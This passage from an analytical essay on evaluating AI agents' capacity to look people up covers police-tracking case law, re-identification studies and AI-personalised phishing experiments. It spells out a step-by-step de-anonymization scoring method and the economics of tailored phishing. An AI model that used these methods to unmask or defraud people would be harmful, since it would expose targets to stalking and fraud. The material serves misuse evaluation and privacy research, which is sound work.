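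The charge is too strong, since Kagan also relied on precision and on the phone's presence in private places. But Alito's question about where the principle stops is hard to answer. Card payments can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or support for a political cause as clearly as location records can, yet the third-party doctrine still leaves bank records unprotected. A court that looked only at ease of access and intimacy would have trouble explaining why the two kinds of records differ. The same uncertainty applies to warrants for everyone who typed a particular search term, which NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) identifies as a likely next dispute.

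### Why ten, and ten times less than what?

Bankston and Soltani concede that a factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". The beeper cut the cost of tracking by a factor of 2.6 and GPS by a factor of nearly 300, so a threshold of 5 or 100 would sort *Knotts* and *Jones* the same way. Ten is easy to remember and apply, but two cases cannot show that surveillance changes in kind at that point. Cost also does not explain *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which the Court found a search because a beeper could reveal what was inside a private home, even though the beeper was no cheaper to use there than on the road.

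Whether a fall in cost counts can depend on which older method is used for comparison. Over one day, GPS is about 27 times cheaper than five cars and 11 times cheaper than a beeper, but only 5 times cheaper than a single agent on foot. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means the beeper. Because GPS tracking costs a flat $240, it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, compared with about 9 hours for five cars. The rule was designed to replace Alito's vague time limit, but it still depends on how long the tracking lasts, and the threshold changes with the older method chosen.

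Comparing a method only with the previous generation also creates trouble once a cheap method is normal. Suppose three new methods arrive in turn, each costing a fifth as much as the last. Together they make surveillance 125 times cheaper, yet none triggers the rule. In the price list, GPS costs only eight times as much as Sprint's $30 fee, so a court that took GPS as the normal method would allow Sprint's phone tracking. Bankston and Soltani avoid this result by placing GPS and phone tracking in the same generation and comparing both with the beeper. That seems sensible, but it makes the "objective" ratio depend on a judgement about history.

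The test of reasonable expectations has a similar weakness. Alito observed in *Jones* that people may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable, and they would then stop expecting more privacy. Kagan guarded against this in *Chatrie* by comparing Location History with what officers could do in the past.

Kerr objected to the reasoning in *Jones* on other grounds. If watching one journey is not a search but watching four weeks of journeys is, then police can carry out a search by combining steps that are each lawful. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, which applies the principle of aggregation to police work. Kerr complained that nobody had explained coherently how to apply it to other kinds of surveillance. He also argued that most people don't know how common surveillance is, so their guesses are a poor basis for law.

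A cost rule answers the objection about guesswork, because a court can check salaries and fees without asking what anyone expected. It does less to settle which steps should be counted together. Kagan raised this difficulty against the government's proposed grace period in *Chatrie*. She asked whether, if six hours of data were free of constitutional limits, an officer could request the morning's data and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon's. She also asked whether state and federal investigators could each take six hours. The majority avoided the problem by treating any access to phone location data as a search, so nobody has to add up separate requests. That works for a defined type of record in a company's database, but it would be much harder to apply to scattered public facts, because treating every lookup as an intrusion would be absurd.

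### Who can now afford it

An alternative is to ask whether people who never did an activity before can now do it. The idea already appears in Alito's opinion in *Jones*, in its remark about investigations of unusual importance and its exception for extraordinary offences. Under the earlier break-even condition, the cases that matter are those whose expected benefit, p × G, lies between the new cost and the old one, because they were not worth pursuing until the cost fell.

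The two tests can give different results. Tracking a car secretly for a week costs $46,200 with five cars, $17,840 with a beeper and $240 with GPS. Suppose a police force would spend up to $20,000 on a burglary case. The beeper makes tracking affordable, even though it is only 2.6 times cheaper than the cars and so does not trigger the tenfold rule. If the force would spend only $1,000, only GPS makes tracking affordable. A method whose cost fell from $10 million to $1 million would trigger the rule even if no one had a use for it at either price.

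Bankston and Soltani report that after *Jones*, the FBI said it had 3,000 GPS devices in use that it had to switch off or cover with warrants. Following 3,000 targets with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the bureau's 13,785. Most of that tracking could not have happened by older means. But some would have happened anyway, since in many cases the FBI replaced GPS with teams of six to eight agents after the ruling. For those targets, GPS had saved money without making new surveillance possible.

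Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the figures in *Chatrie*. Easier access may have contributed to this rapid growth by bringing in new users and new cases. But the figures don't isolate the effect of price, because police were also learning that the method existed, and they couldn't have got the same information with any older technique.

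An affordability test therefore needs evidence of who wanted to do something and what stopped them, which prices alone can't provide. It also invites Scalia's objection, because the same tracking could count as a search when police are investigating a minor theft but not when they are investigating terrorism. That is a problem in constitutional law, where officers need to know the rule before they act, but less of one in a misuse evaluation, where the evaluator has to specify the actor and the purpose anyway. The tenfold rule can still prompt evaluators to look more closely, but it is a poor substitute for finding out who previously couldn't afford the lookup.

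These rulings don't restrict private people. The Fourth Amendment limits governments, and as Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie*, it covers a private party's search only when that party acts for the government. A stalker who tracks a former partner may break other laws, but doesn't have to get a warrant or justify a police budget. Bankston and Soltani's cost figures also fit a stalker poorly, because they consist mostly of wages, and a stalker who follows a victim in the evenings pays none.

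## What re-identification research shows about the earlier barrier

No one has published what it costs to identify the person behind an anonymous record, though the hourly cost of an FBI agent is known. The nearest evidence comes from re-identification research on datasets released without names. This research helps an evaluator tell whether people used to be safe because the clues were missing or because using them took too much work.

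The best-known case began on 18 May 1996, when William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony. The state's Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees, without names but with each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney used these details to find the governor's hospital record, which she sent to his office.

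### Unique, linkable, identified

People cite the Weld case to support claims that need different evidence. A record is unique if nobody else in the population has the same combination of details. It is linkable if a second dataset contains those details alongside a name. It is identified only when somebody has made the link and confirmed that the name is right.

*The Illusory Privacy Problem* (2011) argues that an attacker can link only some of the records that look unique, for two reasons. A record that is unique in a hospital file may have the same details as someone in the wider population who was never in hospital. And a person whose details are unique in the population may not be in the file.

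A second dataset can also exist but be of little use. Almost everyone's face is in a photograph somewhere, and *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether such photographs could identify the people behind anonymous genomes. The best-scoring match was seldom correct, even when the researchers used people's actual visible traits instead of traits predicted from the photographs.

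### ZIP code, birth date and sex

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of the 248 million in the 1990 census) had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. The census did not publish birth dates, so Sweeney compared the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 days × 2 sexes × 6 years = 4,380 combinations. Sweeney counted everyone in that age group as likely to be unique if the ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer of them, and no one if it had more.

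Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the chance that any one of them has a birthday to themselves is then

(364/365)^(n − 1).

Golle could not explain the gap between the two estimates, but suspected the coarse age groups in the 1990 ZIP code data. Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed too, because it counts everyone as unique whenever there are at least as many combinations as people. If 4,380 people are spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them will be unique. In more crowded ZIP codes, the rule undercounts. The higher estimate has remained in wider use than the correction, and Lermen and colleagues still quoted it in 2026.

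Even 63% is most of the country, but the result depends heavily on the full birth date. Golle found that with only the year of birth, the share of unique people falls to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 is one of about 200 with the same details. Neither study included an attempt to name anyone.

### Matching film ratings

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, birth dates or ZIP codes, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that the ratings themselves could single people out, because each person rates only a tiny share of the available films and hardly any two people rate the same set.

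Their method starts with a few films that the target is known to have rated, with approximate ratings and dates. An attacker might learn these from a chat at work. Each film gets a weight that depends on how many subscribers rated it:

weight = 1 / log(number of raters).

With natural logarithms, a blockbuster with 100,000 raters has a weight of about 0.09, and an obscure film with 50 has about 0.26. The obscure film should count for more because knowing that somebody watched it narrows the search far more.

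The attacker then scores every record in the dataset. For each known film, the attacker compares the rating and date with those in the record. Each comparison gives a closeness value, which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The attacker adds the two values, multiplies the sum by the film's weight, and totals the results over all the known films. Suppose the attacker knows that a colleague rated both the blockbuster and the obscure film. A record that matches perfectly on only the blockbuster scores 0.17, while one that matches perfectly on only the obscure film scores 0.51.

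Finally, the attacker checks whether the best record stands out. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, must exceed 1.5. Suppose the highest score is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A runner-up score of 0.17 gives 3.4, so the attacker accepts the match, while a runner-up score of 0.41 gives 1, so the attacker abstains. The attacker needs the option to abstain because Netflix had published the records of only about one in eight subscribers, and the target's might not be among them. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm correctly reported no match with high probability.

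An attacker with eight film ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, could single out 99% of records if the dates were known to within 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were right to within three days. Without dates, an attacker with eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, six of them correct, could single out 84%.

In these experiments, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. The percentages therefore measure how distinctive the records were, assuming the attacker could learn about a named person's films somewhere. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried one real source, public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), but its terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. They found two very strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up. They had no way to confirm either one, and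 called the exercise a proof of concept. They also found two acquaintances in the data, with almost no discrepancies, but those acquaintances had given them their Netflix histories.

### Larger crowds

Location records are just as distinctive. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. To measure this, researchers pick a person at random, take a few points from that person's records (each an hour and a phone antenna), and check whether anyone else's records contain them all. The share of people who can be singled out varies with the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% in Shenzhen, where only 37% of phone users made frequent calls and many people therefore left few location records.

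These figures do not show how an attacker would learn the four points. A colleague or former partner may already know them, but a stranger would have to find them.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* tested whether people become harder to single out as a dataset grows, using the location records of a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. The study estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million, but with a lower bound of 22%, so the extrapolation is much less certain than the measurement.

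With other clues, accuracy falls faster as the pool of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting from small experiments how often a technique will pick the right person out of a larger pool. Its two parameters describe how much the identifying details vary on average and how much of that variation comes from rare combinations. For example, the formula predicts that a technique that is right 99% of the time with 100 candidates and 80% with 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time with 10,000. Across 476 sets of results, predictions for pools ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points.

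An evaluator who has tested an agent on a few hundred candidates could use the same formula to avoid overstating the result, though the formula assumes the right person is always in the pool. Rocher and colleagues also note that techniques based on location or images had worked in large populations, while those based on writing style or phone apps had not.

### What actual attacks achieved

Sceptics point out that few of these studies named anybody. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) screened about 1,500 articles and kept only those in which somebody had re-identified people. They found 14 attacks, 11 of them by researchers. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of records, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% to 48%. The average combines very different attacks. In one, an expert witness named 18 of 20 patients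 from a cancer registry. In another, a journalist named one of 657,000 people whose search queries AOL had released.

In 12 of the 14 attacks, nobody had de-identified the data to an existing standard. Only one attack was on health data that met the American "Safe Harbor" rule, which removes 18 kinds of detail, including full birth dates and the last two digits of ZIP codes. That attack re-identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. A possible reason for the low rate, based on Golle's figures, is that few people are unique once the day and month of birth are removed.

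El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to show whether proper de-identification works. They also warned that the average success rate of published attacks could be too high, because failed attacks are less interesting to publish, or too low, because people who re-identify data for bad reasons keep quiet. One anecdote concerned a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry. A 2015 correction to the review disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company. This is a reason to check the review's judgements about which data were properly de-identified, which readers can do using its table of attacks.

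Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, questioned the Weld re-identification because the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population. Someone missing from the list could have shared Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Barth-Jones used the same formula as Golle and a count of 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code to estimate a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. That calculation counts all the other men as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. If 35% of the other men were missing from the list, as among Cambridge adults generally, the chance rises to about 85%.

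Barth-Jones's other, stronger point is that newspapers had reported Weld's hospital, tests and next-day discharge, so anyone could have recognised his record without a voter list. Weld's case is therefore a poor guide to the risk for ordinary patients, whose hospital stays do not make the news. His record was no less identifiable, though, because the news coverage was itself a second dataset with his name in it.

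Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, answered the broader argument that gaps in the data give people deniability. In their example, an employer finds one record in an insurer's published sample that fits an employee with breast cancer, and the insurer replies that it could belong to someone outside the sample. They built a statistical model that learns from a sample how personal details go together, and then estimates the chance, p, that a random person has a given combination. In a population of n people, the chance that a matching record is unique is

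(1 − p)^(n − 1).

The model was trained on 1% samples and tested on populations for which the full data were available. When it rated a record more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time. So an employer can often tell whether a match is reliable, even from a small sample.

The model estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique, close to Barth-Jones's 62%. Its estimate that Sweeney had the right record was higher, at 77%, because an attacker choosing between two equally good candidates is still right half the time. The two sides nearly agree on the arithmetic but disagree on whether a match that is probably right counts as a breach of privacy. I suspect it would for a patient whose employer acts on it.

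Rocher and colleagues also estimated that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In their abstract, they extend this to Americans in general, who "would be correctly re-identified in any dataset" with those details. This treats uniqueness as identification, but an attacker would still need the same 15 details attached to a name.

The best evidence of identification comes from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and health information. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney's team reviewed 1,130 volunteers, of whom 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team identified 241 of them by name using voter lists and other public records. The project checked the names against its own files, and AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* gives their accuracy as 84%, or 97% if nicknames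 count as matches.

Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* replied that the study did not discredit de-identification. That is fair, since the profiles showed details that Safe Harbor would have removed. But a misuse evaluator is interested in what people actually make public, and these volunteers had made enough public to be re-identified.

The studies with the most striking percentages confirmed the fewest names.

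| Study | Share of people or records that were unique | Source of names | People confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney, on the 1990 census | 87% (61% according to Golle) | None | None |
| Narayanan and Shmatikov, on Netflix | 99%, from eight ratings with dates | A few dozen IMDb users | None from IMDb |
| de Montjoye and colleagues, on phone locations | 95%, from four points | None | None |
| Rocher and colleagues, on Massachusetts | 99.98%, from 15 details | None | None |
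| Sweeney's team, on the Personal Genome Project | No estimate | Voter lists and public records | About 200 to 230 |

### What was scarce

Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous accounts stayed safe because an attacker needed either structured data, which an algorithm could match, or many hours of a skilled investigator's time. The studies above suggest that the attacker also needed a second dataset with names. On this view, the clues were often sufficient decades ago, but people lacked the means to join them.

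If that is right, it should be possible to name people in a dataset once someone supplies what was missing. This happened in the Personal Genome Project, where volunteers had entered their details in structured fields that could be matched to voter lists. The AOL data were free text, so reporters had to do the matching by hand, which was easier because one woman had searched for her own name and town. More recently, language models have matched accounts using ordinary prose, where an adapted version of the Netflix method found almost no matches.

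In the Safe Harbor study, by contrast, the attackers had skill and a second dataset but still identified almost nobody, because the file no longer contained the necessary details. An easier search would have helped them only if it found those details elsewhere. Access controls can also prevent re-identification, not just make it more laborious. *What is the patient re-identification risk*, a review of research on medical notes, found no published method of re-identifying patients where the data holder strictly limits access and prevents linking to other data. An evaluation that treated such records as merely laborious to identify would exaggerate what an agent adds.

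Some people could easily get the data needed for re-identification. The Cambridge voter list cost $20. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, observed that companies mostly join their records without clever matching, because the records already contain scrambled versions of the same phone number or email address. A data broker therefore had little need for the Netflix method, but an outsider trying to identify a pseudonymous account without a shared identifier had few alternatives.

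The evidence on skilled labour is the weakest. Researchers carried out most of the known attacks, but this could be either because the work needed rare skills or because many other people who could do it had no reason to or never told anyone. The banker in the anecdote had a motive and a list of names, and may not have needed much expertise.

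## Whom the cost of searching held back

Easier lookup adds harm only where the work of searching was the obstacle, and attackers faced different obstacles. The banker who looked for his customers in a cancer registry already had their names, so a search agent would have helped him little. Someone who wanted to defraud 10,000 strangers would have had to research each of them, and an agent could save almost all of that work.

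### Fraudsters

The best evidence concerns spear phishing, because researchers have tested it on real people. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for a person, read about two to five sources and compiled a profile, which a language model then used to write an email. The researchers rated 88% of the profiles as accurate and comprehensive. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person.

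The volunteers were fairly easy targets because they came from universities and had given the researchers their affiliation and field, which helped the tool tell them apart from people with the same name. The tool profiled only about 50 of the 101 volunteers, those who were to receive AI-written emails.

When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, the search took 23 minutes per target and the email another 10. The search alone would cost about $13.50 at the average American wage they used, $34.55 an hour, and $2.14 at the average Russian wage, $5.47 an hour. The tool did both jobs for about four cents, so it made the research at least 300 times cheaper for a fraudster on the American wage and at least 50 times cheaper for one on the Russian wage.

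Of the people who received the automated emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received an ordinary scam email. Emails by human experts also got 54%. But the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group of recipients. They knew the recipients were students and researchers, but looked up nothing about them individually. The experiment shows that an agent can research people cheaply, but not that the research led to more clicks than one well-chosen message would have. Heiding and colleagues expect a single message to do worse with a more varied audience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

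Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their system started with only email addresses and found public information linked to 52% of them, so it could not target nearly half of the staff this way.

| Type of email | Share who clicked | Work per email |
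|---|---|---|
| Same message to everyone | About 4% | Almost none |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 45 seconds of computing, under $0.03 |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% (of 99 people) | Seven minutes |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. This somewhat overstates the effect, because most people who got the generic emails had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. Among those with such information, the click rate for generic emails was 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group, so the like-for-like gain is closer to a doubling. However, the staff had been warned to expect phishing and the system used small open models, so a fraudster with a better model and unsuspecting targets would probably do better.

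Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of who could afford the research. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth about $3.20. At the German click rates, a generic email then earns about 13 cents on average, an AI-personalised one 32 cents and a hand-personalised one 77 cents. Personalising by hand therefore adds 64 cents per email. The seven minutes of work cost 64 cents at the Russian wage, where the fraudster would barely break even, and $4.03 at the American wage, where he would lose money. Personalising with AI adds 19 cents and costs less than three, so it would be profitable for both fraudsters.

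The weak point in this calculation is the 2.35%, which Heiding and colleagues took from legitimate marketing because they had no credible figure for fraud. At their lowest estimate, 0.6%, AI personalisation adds only about five cents per email. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this omission makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

Finding more information does not always help the fraudster. In the German study, people with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of the personalised emails, half the rate of everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the specific details, which made the emails less convincing. An evaluator who scored an agent by the number of facts it collected would have ranked the people with the longest profiles as the most exposed.

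The details also have to be right. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the details themselves and knew that the emails were fake, so the study is better evidence of what makes a message believable than of how often an agent's research would succeed.

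Some criminals already have more information than they can read. Carlini and colleagues considered an attacker who has broken into a victim's computer. Ransomware gangs usually lock the files and demand payment to unlock them, because nobody has time to search each victim's files for something more valuable. To test whether a model could do that search, the researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The model read each employee's emails, described the people they corresponded with, and found that one man was having an affair with a colleague.

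Processing the whole collection that way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee. A search of one million web images for private financial documents cost about a cent per image and found 12, or one for every $830 spent. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2025 that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected falling prices to change that. The files in the first case are stolen, so searching them isn't OSINT, but the obstacle is still the labour of finding the few facts that matter.

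### Stalkers and political attackers

A stalker usually wants to find one person and may spend weeks doing it, so a saving of $10 or $100 matters much less than to a fraudster. A stalker who is a former partner may already know the victim's workplace, relatives and habits. The search is hardest when the victim has moved to get away.

Data brokers sold this kind of help long before AI agents existed. In 1999 Liam Youens paid an online investigation company, Docusearch, $45 for Amy Boyer's social security number and $109 for the address of her workplace. A subcontractor got the address by phoning Boyer under a false pretext. Youens drove there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that an investigator must take reasonable care before disclosing such information to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable result of selling it.

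Political attackers often have an easier search because many officials' addresses appear in property records or on people-search sites. An FBI affidavit from June 2025 described notebooks belonging to the man charged with murdering the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. The notebooks contained the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 people-search sites.

The price of an address did not stop either man. These cases don't show how many people gave up because the search was too hard, since those people leave no court records. An agent would make the most difference to someone who gives up easily, or whose target's new address is not yet in any broker's file and has to be pieced together from photographs, club newsletters and relatives' posts.

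An agent could also remove a witness. Youens had to give his name and credit card details to a company whose staff could have asked why he wanted the information. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer doesn't have to deal with anyone. In the earlier inequality that includes punishment, this lowers the chance of getting caught, q, as well as the lookup cost, c.

### Governments

Carlini and colleagues write that states planning sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need, so language models probably add little. That seems right when a state is investigating a single suspect, because an intelligence agency can assign a team to that person, but it is less convincing when the state is investigating a whole population.

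At 23 minutes each, basic profiles of 100 million people would occupy nearly 15,000 FBI agents, more than the bureau employs, for a year. A government might be able to afford the wages, about $1.9 billion, but the agents could do nothing else. The AI agent that Chen and colleagues built would produce the same number of profiles for less than $300 million and need few staff.

This possibility became part of a public dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave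 the company three days to drop them, and it refused on 26 February.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

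Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026). He called the Pentagon's request to Anthropic simple common sense and said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

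The two sides were partly addressing different questions. If mass surveillance is illegal, a contract limited to lawful uses already forbids it, and accepting Anthropic's exception would require the department to give up only the principle that a supplier should not set the rules. But if buying records and joining them with AI is lawful, as Amodei argued, the department's wording would allow it. *Chatrie*, decided four months later, did not settle whether this is lawful, because the police had obtained the data from Google with a warrant rather than buying it.

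In March, Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued over the label, which rested on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the department's concern that overly restricted models might shut down during military operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide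 "how best to balance the competing risks".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The case is about procurement powers and free speech, so it may end without a ruling on whether joining purchased records counts as surveillance.

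The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a reminder to misuse evaluators that a wealthy actor can still lack labour. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical". His remark does not show that any agency has used an AI model for such profiling.

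### What brokers already sell

If a stalker could buy an address in 1999 and a government can buy location records today, an agent may add very little. This objection is serious, and for addresses it is largely correct. A broker has already combined the records and sells the result to many customers, so the price of each lookup is low. An agent that finds the same address for $3 may not be cheaper than the broker. An evaluator who compared the agent only with a person visiting county offices would greatly exaggerate what it adds.

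The objection is weaker for information that brokers do not organise. Brokers build their files around names, addresses, phone numbers and other details that computers can match easily. Those files are much less useful for working out who wrote a series of anonymous posts about a workplace, a sick child and a conference in Denver. That used to take a patient reader, but Lermen and colleagues' language models succeeded at this kind of matching. Broker files are also much less useful for finding an address that appears only in the background of a photograph.

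Governments fall somewhere in between. Ordinary software can already join many of the records they buy. An agent adds more when they want to combine those records with messages, posts and documents, or to interpret a person's movements.

Among private attackers, the biggest change may be for people who want to unmask an anonymous critic. No broker sells the critic's identity, and few of these people have the skill to find it themselves. They can do harm simply by publishing the name, whereas a fraudster who finds a victim's details still has to get paid, and a stalker still has to travel.

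### Who gains from cheaper lookup

The break-even condition applies to useful searches too. A local newspaper may suspect that a councillor has a hidden interest in a building company but be unable to spare a reporter for a week to read company filings. An insurer may pay a doubtful $500 claim because investigating it would cost more. When lookup takes less time and money, both can pursue cases they used to drop. Palmieri and colleagues found a shortage of investigative capacity, which suggests that this matters.

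People looking for missing relatives have a similar problem. Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, organises volunteers to search public sources for clues about missing people. The volunteers would hardly be needed if searching took no effort. Anything that makes lookup harder for a man hunting a former wife who has fled also makes it harder for these families.

Checking one's own exposure is the easiest use to defend. Heiding and colleagues suggest that a profiling tool could show people which details about them are useful to attackers but not to themselves, so that they could delete those first. A person checking their own exposure needs only one search and can immediately see which results are wrong. The benefit is limited because a university cannot remove its staff directory and a job seeker may need a public profile. Czybik and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary details instead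 of trying to remove everything.

Nobody has measured these gains in a way that allows comparison with the harms. The gains do not make an agent less capable of misuse, so they should not lower its score in a dangerous-capability evaluation. They matter when a developer decides what to do about a high score, since blocking every search for a person would also stop the reporter and the families.

The table covers the attackers' side. An evaluator can use it to check whether a test measures the step that used to stop each attacker.

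| Actor | Former obstacle | What becomes cheap | Later step that still limits harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a long list of targets | Research cost more than the average target was worth | A profile and a tailored email | Persuading the victim to pay, then moving the money |
| Extortionist with stolen files | Too much material to read | Finding the secret a victim would pay to hide | Contacting the victim and collecting payment |
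| Stalker whose victim has moved | Scattered clues, or having to ask somebody | Piecing together a new address | Travel and the risk of arrest |
| Political attacker | Often very little, since brokers and public records list many addresses | Compiling a list of targets | Travel and the target's security |
| Person unmasking an anonymous critic | Skill and many hours of reading | Linking ordinary writing to a name | Almost none, because publishing a name is free |
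| Government profiling a population | Too few staff to join and interpret the records | Profiles of millions of people | Legal limits, oversight and the staff needed to act on the profiles |

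## What to compare the agent with

To measure what an agent adds for a fraudster or a stalker, an evaluator has to decide what that person would have used without it. AI companies make the same decision for weapons and hacking in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the results that require stronger safeguards. The frameworks contain little about looking people up, but an evaluator who borrows their wording also adopts their comparison, which can determine whether cheaper lookup counts as a new capability.

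### What OpenAI's framework counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an area of capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be net new, meaning that the outcome could not be produced with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The framework gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline.

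An agent that profiles strangers for $3 each would meet the net-new criterion as worded, because a lower price is enough. A private detective in 2021 could have produced one such profile, but not for $3, and few individuals could have paid for thousands.

The criterion only decides which areas OpenAI tracks, though. Each area has its own thresholds, which treat savings in time and money differently. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Unlimited access means the price of the tools is not an obstacle, but the threshold doesn't specify how long the novice may spend using them. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks. OpenAI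 is concerned there about an increase in the attacks that already happen, so a model can cross the threshold without doing anything a skilled hacker couldn't do.

Suppose an agent can research 10,000 people for a fraudster in a day. A lookup threshold modelled on the cyber one would count this as a new capability, because research was the bottleneck. A threshold modelled on the biological one might not, because a novice with unlimited access to search engines and people-search sites could have researched any of the 10,000, given enough time.

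OpenAI goes furthest in treating speed as a capability when it comes to AI that improves AI. A model can reach the top level, "Critical", by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. It doesn't have to discover anything that human researchers could not have found. OpenAI doesn't say how it derived the fivefold ratio, which is half the tenfold ratio Bankston and Soltani proposed for police tracking.

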